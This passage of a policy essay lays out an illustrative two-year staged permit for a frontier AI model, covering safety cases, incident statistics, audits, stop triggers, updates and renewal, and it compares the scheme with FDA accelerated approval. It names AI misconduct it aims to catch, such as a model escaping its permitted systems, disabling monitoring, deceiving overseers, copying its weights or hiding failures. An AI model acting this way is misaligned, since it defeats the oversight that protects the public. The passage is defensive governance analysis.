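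Congress also has to choose a starting date. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long. This example keeps the immediate emergency power and starts the ban after nine months. The agency would probably not be fully staffed by then, so the permit has to work even when the agency is slow.

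### The application and the safety case

Larkfield applies in two parts. Thirty days before training, it sends a short document on the abilities it expects, its security and its testing plans. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a similar path, in which companies first notify the government of large training runs and might later have to argue that each run is acceptably safe, as the builders of nuclear power plants do. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) would require a safety case for release before development begins. Larkfield can't provide most of the evidence for one that early, because it does not yet know what Tern will be able to do. But security is best checked before training, since thieves can take the weights as soon as they exist.

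After training, Larkfield submits the full safety case. It has to give evidence that:

- skilled testers cannot get significant help with a mass-casualty weapon from Tern with its safeguards off, or, if they can, that the safeguards withstand determined attack
- Tern keeps to the tools and systems it has permission to use
- Larkfield's monitoring notices when Tern does not
- outsiders and dishonest employees cannot readily steal the weights
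- Larkfield can stop every copy within an hour

A fixed list of tests would be cheaper, make models easy to compare, and let a start-up know exactly what to prepare for. However, developers would train their models to pass it, and a list written in January would miss a danger discovered in June. A safety case can be adapted to the model, but the company that wants the permit writes it, so reviewers have to find what it left out. In the example, which combines the two approaches, Larkfield writes the case and the agency runs a few tests itself, including some that Larkfield has never seen.

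Larkfield bears the burden of proof. Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Larkfield will want to keep much of the case secret. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined a similar problem in the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, which would let developers redact their public reports to protect security and trade secrets. Khan considers these categories broad enough to cover almost anything. She suggests that developers file an unredacted version with a regulator and that someone settle disputes over the redactions. The illustrative permit includes both measures. Full publication would let more experts check the case but would also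 show attackers how the safeguards work.

### What the agency has to find

The agency grants the permit if it finds that Tern, using the first-stage tools, is no more likely than a fixed reference model to cause a serious incident, and that the tests support the safety case on catastrophic harm. The FRONTIER Act would instead weigh expected benefits against catastrophic risk, which is closer to what the public cares about but much harder to do consistently.

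Officials could do the testing themselves or license private firms to do it. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would both use private verifiers, who can probably hire experts faster than a government can. Khan points out that there are only about five frontier labs and that a government-run assessment could be quicker and more independent. With so few applicants, she is probably right. The agency could add private testers later if more labs applied.

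The agency has 90 days to decide. OpenAI's framework would require an evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block the model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline. Khan observes that such a requirement binds companies only as far as the agency can keep up. But if a missed deadline meant refusal, an understaffed agency could keep a model off the market by doing nothing, as NHTSA did with GM's cars. In the example, a missed deadline gives Larkfield only the first stage, provided Tern has not failed any of the agency's tests.

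Funding the agency is a serious problem. The Great American AI Act, a draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to LawAI. If five developers each submitted six models a year, CAISI would receive 30 applications, or one every 12 days, with about seven open at any time. It could spend $3.3 million on each if it did nothing else. That would pay for a lot of testing. A few difficult cases at once could still overwhelm the staff, but giving slow cases only the first stage would limit the damage.

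A refusal must come with published reasons, and Larkfield can appeal to a court. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who oppose licensing, responded to the June order against Anthropic by asking Congress for clear standards and transparent procedures (*What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, Out of Control). A permit with published tests and deadlines would provide much of that, though they would still object to needing permission at all.

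### The first stage

Tern starts with 200 organisations whose identities Larkfield has checked. It can write and run code in a closed environment and read documents the organisations supply, but it cannot reach the internet. Each organisation may give it up to 150 tasks over six weeks, or 30,000 in all. Two more weeks follow with no new tasks, because some damage takes time to appear.

A person reviews every result before it leaves the closed environment, much as doctors had to approve the first prescriptions that Doctronic's system renewed in Utah. A result that would have caused a serious incident counts as one even if the reviewer stops it. At 15 minutes a task and $100 an hour, the reviews would take 7,500 hours, occupy about 31 people for the six weeks, and cost $750,000. That is little compared with the roughly $140 million in computing power needed to train a model at the threshold.

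Limits on customers fill a gap in company policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that developers' safety frameworks specify precautions for more capable models but include little about who may use them. Vetting customers makes deliberate misuse less likely while the safeguards are new. But vetting favours large organisations, which are easier to vet, so the permit reserves 50 of the 200 places for small firms and universities.

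A developer could also release a model in stages. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested starting with research papers, then offering hosted access, and finally publishing the weights. Outside researchers would learn more that way. But the illustrative permit has to be able to expire, and published weights can't be recalled, so the permit stops at hosted access.

Khan warns that audits and evaluations can be a barrier for a start-up entering the frontier tier. A company that can train a frontier model can afford the fee and the reviewers, but delay is a bigger burden, so the agency considers applicants without an existing permit first.

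### How large the next stage can be

Suppose Tern completes all 30,000 tasks without a serious incident. By the rule of three, its true incident rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 30,000, or 1 in 10,000. If Larkfield then opened Tern to everyone and it performed 100 million tasks, that rate would produce 10,000 serious incidents.

More generally, suppose a model completes n tasks without an incident and the next stage has m tasks. The upper bound on the rate is 3/n, so the evidence is still compatible with

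m × 3/n = 3 × (m/n)

incidents in the next stage. The result depends only on how many times larger the next stage is. A tenfold increase could bring up to 30 expected incidents, whether it goes from 30,000 tasks to 300,000 or from 3 million to 30 million. The jump from 30,000 to 100 million multiplies the number of tasks by about 3,333, which gives the 10,000.

The agency would not wait for all 30 incidents. Suppose Tern's rate is 1 in 10,000 and Larkfield needs a week to notice an incident and stop. Tern would cause about five incidents in that week at a pace of 300,000 tasks in six weeks, and about 190 at 100 million tasks a year. Faster detection makes larger steps safer, as it does with robotaxi fleets.

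Safely completing 30,000 tasks in a closed environment is poor evidence of what Tern will do when a new tool gives it access to a customer's passwords. In the example, each tool therefore has its own count, which starts at 30,000.

| Stage | Customers | Closed coding and supplied documents | Reading the open web | Acting in customers' accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–8 | 200 vetted organisations | 30,000 tasks | None | None |
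| Weeks 9–16 | 2,000 vetted organisations | 300,000 | 30,000 | None |
| Weeks 17–24 | Any verified organisation | 3 million | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| Weeks 25–32 | The public | No limit | 3 million | 300,000 |
| Weeks 33–40 | The public | No limit | No limit | 3 million |

The limits on task numbers end after week 40 if every stage goes well. Including the agency's 90 days, it would take about a year before Larkfield could sell Tern without those limits. That delay is a heavy burden in an industry that replaces its best models every few months, and people would also wait longer for the benefits. Larkfield could shorten the schedule by adding all three tools at once, but if something then went wrong at scale, the agency would have little evidence about the riskiest tool. A fairer way to save time is to let a developer's next model start at a later stage if it uses the same tools and controls.

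The task counts cause little of this delay. A service that handled 10 million tasks a day would reach 30,000 in under five minutes. Most of the eight weeks is to give people time to discover the harm. Faulty code, for example, may work well until someone attacks it.

### What the counts miss

The calculation assumes the tasks are independent. If each organisation gave 150 nearly identical tasks to Tern, and they all succeeded or failed together, the first stage would provide only 200 independent trials, and the upper bound would be 1.5 percent instead of 0.01 percent. Larkfield therefore has to recruit varied customers and report how similar their tasks are.

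The bound also holds only if reviewers notice every incident. If they caught only half, it would double to 1 in 5,000. The agency can check how well reviewers catch failures by secretly planting known ones among the results. If reviewers catch all 59 planted failures, the agency can be 95 percent confident that they catch at least 95 percent of failures like those. Real failures may be harder to notice than planted ones, especially if the model hides them.

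The agency has to decide what rate of serious incidents it will accept. After 3 million clean tasks with a tool, the bound is 1 in a million, which would still allow 100 serious incidents a year at 100 million tasks. Lowering the bound to one incident a year would take 300 million clean tasks, or three years of use at that pace, so the agency cannot require that under a two-year permit. If 100 incidents a year would be intolerable, the agency should restrict the tool rather than hope the true rate is lower.

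Counting incidents doesn't work for the worst harms. If Tern caused a catastrophe once in every billion tasks on average, it would still have a 99 percent chance of completing the roughly 10 million tasks in the limited stages without one. Even a much slower schedule would hardly change this. For such harms, the permit relies on tests for dangerous abilities, attempts to break the safeguards, security, and limits on tools. Tern cannot advance if it falls short on any of these, however good its record is.

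Malicious users pose a similar problem. Most will arrive when Tern opens to the public in week 25, and a record with vetted customers is weak evidence of how well the safeguards will resist them. So the agency repeats its attacks on the safeguards just before that stage.

### Incident notices and reports

Larkfield must notify the agency within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and send the full transcripts within seven days, as Nuro had to do with its crash data. A single report after 15 days, as in California, might be more accurate, but the agency may need to act before then. Requiring two reports allows for both early action and accuracy.

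The permit lists the events that count:

- an injury, or a financial loss above $100,000
- entry into any computer system without permission
- an attempt by Tern to disable monitoring, deceive its overseers or copy its own weights
- theft of the weights by anyone
- a defeat of the safeguards that gives a user significant help with a weapon

Most of these count even if nobody is hurt. The Great American AI Act draft did not require actual harm either, but it left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A broader definition such as "any safety failure" would cover unexpected events better than a list, but vague terms can take years to settle. Khan notes that Congress passed a cyber incident reporting law in 2022, and that four years later the term "reportable incident" still had no settled definition. The agency can add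 an event to the illustrative list after 30 days' notice.

Each month Larkfield also reports how many tasks used each tool, how many actions its controls blocked, how often a person had to intervene, and the results of the planted failures. Blocked actions are much more common than incidents, so a rise in them can show up early. But Larkfield could also lower that number by loosening its controls, so the agency has to read it alongside the other figures. The totals are published, unlike the reports that Nuro sent to NHTSA.

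A permit does not protect Larkfield from lawsuits. Congress could offer that protection to attract applicants and encourage frankness, but injured people would then bear the losses from the agency's mistakes. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) also opposed treating compliance as immunity. As a smaller incentive, Larkfield pays no fine for an incident it reports on time, but it remains liable to the victims.

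### Independent access to the logs

Larkfield keeps a full record of each task for two years, including Tern's written reasoning and every action it took. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would also make companies preserve forensic records, according to Rep. Lieu's office. Investigators may not know what to search for until long after a task ends, so Larkfield doesn't delete the records after 90 days, although doing so would cost less and better protect customers' privacy. To limit the intrusion, auditors run their searches on Larkfield's servers and open a customer's files only when a search flags them.

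The agency chooses the auditor, and Larkfield pays through the agency. Letting companies hire their own auditors is faster. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to have external safety auditors in place by 31 December 2026. But an auditor who depends on the company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

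Software has to search all the records for signs of trouble, because reading transcripts at random can miss rare misconduct. An auditor who read 30,000 of 3 million transcripts and found nothing wrong could still have missed misconduct in as many as 1 in 10,000 tasks, or about 300 cases. People also read a random sample to find out what the software misses.

### Moving up, staying or stopping

Tern moves to the next stage when it has completed its tasks without a serious incident, the reviewers have caught the planted failures, and the agency's latest tests have raised no new concern. The agency has two weeks to object. If an official decided each promotion case by case, they could take unusual facts into account, but this would encourage lobbying and make it harder for a company to know what to aim for.

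One serious incident extends a stage by 58 percent, for example from 3 million tasks to about 4.7 million, and Tern moves up if it completes the extra tasks without another incident. The extension mainly helps models well below the incident limit. If Tern's true rate were 1 incident in 10 million tasks, the extension would raise its chance of moving up after a 3-million-task stage from 74 percent to 93 percent. If its rate were exactly at the limit of 1 in a million, its chance would rise only from 5 percent to just under 8 percent. After a second incident, Tern stays at its current stage until Larkfield has found the cause and the agency has accepted the fix.

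Some events trigger an immediate stop. If Tern breaks out of its permitted systems or tampers with monitoring, Larkfield must switch off the tool involved for every customer within an hour. If someone steals the weights, all expansion stops while the agency investigates. Only the agency can lift a stop, and it must decide within ten working days of receiving Larkfield's explanation.

An automatic stop does not require an official willing to order it, but it gives Larkfield a reason to call an escape a minor fault. The auditor therefore classifies each event, and Larkfield can lose the whole permit for hiding one. A separate emergency power should cover dangers that no one foresaw when writing the permit. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’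 under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

### Changes to the model

Larkfield will want to improve Tern many times in two years. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require a new public report for a "substantially modified" model, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026). That phrase may be precise enough for a report, but lawyers would argue about it constantly if it decided whether a company had to stop selling an update. The illustrative permit therefore refers to changes that an inspector can check.

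| Change | What Larkfield must do |
|---|---|
| Stricter safeguards or a bug fix, with no further training | Install it at once and notify the agency within 24 hours |
| Further training, or permission to work unsupervised for more than twice as long | Repeat the agency's tests, then run the new version beside the old one for 30,000 clean tasks with each tool |
| A new tool | Add to the safety case and start that tool at 30,000 tasks |
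| A new model trained from scratch, or a dangerous-ability score above the permit's limit | Apply again, reusing the evidence on security, monitoring and shutdown |

The old version keeps serving customers while Larkfield tries out the new one. At the second stage's pace, 30,000 tasks take about four days, and Larkfield then waits two more weeks to see whether any delayed harm appears.

Restarting from the first stage after every update would seem safer, but Larkfield might put off useful repairs to avoid a restart. The agency could instead let Larkfield decide which changes are important. That would cause no delay, but Larkfield would probably classify very few changes as important.

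The 30,000 tasks can reveal only a large decline in safety, so they cannot show that an updated model is as safe as one that has completed 3 million clean tasks. The agency assumes that most of the old record still applies, and it has to justify that assumption with the tests. The agency compares each version with the fixed reference model to catch gradual drift.

### Expiry and renewal

Critics of provisional approval worry that officials will renew it out of habit. This worry can be checked against the long record of American drug regulation. Under accelerated approval, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company sell a drug on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, and requires later trials to confirm that it helps patients.

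The FDA granted accelerated approval to 167 uses of cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 102 of them (61 percent) had full approval, 31 had been withdrawn and 34 were still open, according to *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*. The withdrawn uses had stayed approved for a median of 3.8 years, longer than the median of 3.1 years that the successful ones took to win full approval.

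The trials often ran late. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* found that the FDA allowed a median of 3.5 years, and that 54 of the 100 trials completed or due by September 2021 were late, including 13 of the 14 for blood diseases. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* covers 52 uses of drugs that the FDA had singled out as potential breakthroughs. By January 2024, companies had fulfilled half of the requirements for these uses and had not started on seven. Those they fulfilled took a median of 27.6 months, longer than Larkfield's two-year permit.

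Some of these approvals were recent, so a company with an open requirement has not necessarily neglected it. This probably explains part of the result in *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs*, where 10 of 14 accelerated approvals from the later years of the study were still waiting for confirmation. The record suggests that companies usually produce the evidence, but that a deadline alone does not make them produce it on time.

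One likely reason is that a drug company can sell to every eligible patient from the first day, so it gains little by finishing the trial early and may lose the product. Larkfield has better incentives during the stages, since it cannot get more customers or tools until it delivers the evidence. After week 40 it has all the customers and tools it wanted, so the expiry date has to provide the incentive.

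Larkfield must apply for renewal by month 18, with an auditor's report on the whole period. The agency decides by month 21. If the agency is late, Tern can continue for up to 90 days after the permit ends, but with no new tools and no updates except safety fixes. NHTSA's open-ended extension protects customers from a slow regulator but lets a temporary permission become permanent. A hard stop at 24 months would prevent this but could cut off hospitals and businesses that had done nothing wrong.

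Officials may still find it hard to switch off a product that millions of people use. They are more likely to act if they have milder options, so the agency can renew the permit but exclude a particular tool or cover fewer tasks. It can renew only once, so after four years Tern has to leave the market unless there is a general standard it can comply with.

### Turning permits into a standard

The agency must propose a general standard within three years of the first permit, using the incident rates, planted failures and audits from all the companies. The standard would put Larkfield and its competitors under the same terms. It would also go through public notice and comment and need a reasoned basis, as Khan says binding rules normally do. Separate permits are easier to adapt as models change, but Khan points out that an agency able to change its own requirements is always open to influence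 from the best-informed company.

For common harms, developers could then certify their own models, as car makers do. Models that can give significant help with a mass-casualty weapon would still need approval before release, because no number of incident-free tasks could show that their safeguards will always work.

State laws would stay in force in the meantime. Khan warns that if Congress overrides them before the federal tests and definitions exist, developers could spend years under neither the state laws nor a federal standard. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three main federal bills, including the revised FRONTIER Act, would now override stronger state laws. In the example, federal law replaces a state requirement only once the agency has finished a standard on the same subject, so California's reporting rules would still apply to Tern throughout its first two years.
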